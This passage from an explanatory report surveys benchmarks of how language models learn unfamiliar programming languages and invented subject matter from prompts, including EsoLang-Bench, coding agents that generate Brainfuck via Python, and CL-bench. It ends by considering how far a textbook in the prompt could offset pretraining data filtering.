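Programming languages allow a stricter test, because a program either works or doesn't. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses languages that programmers invented as jokes or puzzles, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. These languages are rare in training data but not absent. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories, depending on the language it is compared with. On 80 problems that the best models solved every time in Python, five leading models solved 0% to 11% in the rare languages.

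In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models work as agents on four of these languages. An agent could run its programs, see the errors and try again before submitting an answer. The table compares their average scores with those on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, mostly in Python:

| Model | Ordinary programming | Unfamiliar languages |
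|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |

Models that perform similarly on familiar work differ widely on unfamiliar work. Within each family, the larger, more expensive model did much better, though developers do not publish the models' parameter counts, and GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.4 mini.

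The best agents usually wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. Python let them name things that Brainfuck can represent only by position. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, the number of problems Opus solved fell from 64 out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4's total fell from 79 to 29.

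The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker models. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the method. A library of working Python tools, with no solutions in it, raised Sonnet's score to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method when given the tools, but could not build the tools from a description.

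An agent can learn more from documentation if it can test what it reads. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie, a new programming language, by exploring its documentation and running code. The agent did significantly better than fine-tuned models and models given retrieved passages. But it depended on well-organised documentation and informative error messages, which many subjects lack.

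### Documents written for the test

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, is the broadest test of learning from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented some of the content, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real facts and definitions, and used very recent or obscure material. To check that the knowledge was absent from training, the researchers removed the documents from the prompt, and the success rate fell below 1%.

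With the documents, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those scores are a year old, and the marking is very strict, because a model has to meet every criterion in a task, about 17 on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about 24% of the tasks. A person who wants help with a new subject might find such a model much more useful than they would expect from its score.

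The success rate depended on what the models had to do with the text. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved finding and applying legal or technical regulations, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those based on a new mathematical system. The models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to work out a pattern from data or act within a simulated environment. Similarly, in the hidden-city experiment, GPT-3.5 could not identify a city from 200 distances in its prompt.

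Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and many failures had more than one. Better models ignored relevant parts of the document less often, but all ten models misapplied what they had read in at least 60% of their failures. Models also did worse with longer documents, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

Later work suggests that how the documents are presented is not the main problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models use the CL-bench documents gained little over supplying the full text. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with images and charts, distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information, and learning new knowledge, and treats the last as the hardest.

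CL-bench provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because most of the companies don't publish how large their models are. Newer models did not always do better. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than its predecessor.

### What a filtered model brings to a textbook

The facts that a filtered model is least likely to reconstruct are among the easiest to supply in a prompt. A model can't deduce the error of Harrison's watch, but it can read the figure in a reference text. The text provides the contingent facts, and the model works out some of the consequences. Filtering is therefore weakest against a user who has the right book and a model that reasons well.

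How much the model can do with the book also depends on what it learned from related data. The models in Ravikumar's study scored about twice as high on Tuatschin as on Kalamang before reading anything about either, probably because they had trained on related Romansh text. The coding agents relied on Python, which is to Brainfuck roughly what general biology is to virology. A model whose developers filtered out virology but kept the rest of biology would also have related knowledge to draw on. Kalamang has no well-documented relative, so it may be a poor guide to how much such a model could learn from a virology textbook.

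Removing adjacent data might weaken learning from the prompt as well as inference during training. Researchers could test this by giving the same textbook to models trained on weakly and strictly filtered data, then setting problems that the textbook doesn't answer. None of the studies of grammars, programming languages or CL-bench compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they show what models can do with an unfamiliar subject but not how much of the forget gap a textbook would close.

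The method of filtering may matter too. Petty and colleagues found that GPT-5 translated worse into Cyrillic than into Latin letters and worse still into Hebrew, though the rules were the same. With Hebrew vowel marks, it got no sentences right. Having the correct rule in the prompt was not enough when the model had to write unfamiliar strings of characters. A model trained with token removal might have similar trouble with a textbook full of the removed terms. Document filtering leaves more of the vocabulary in the training data, so a model trained that way would probably use the same textbook more easily.
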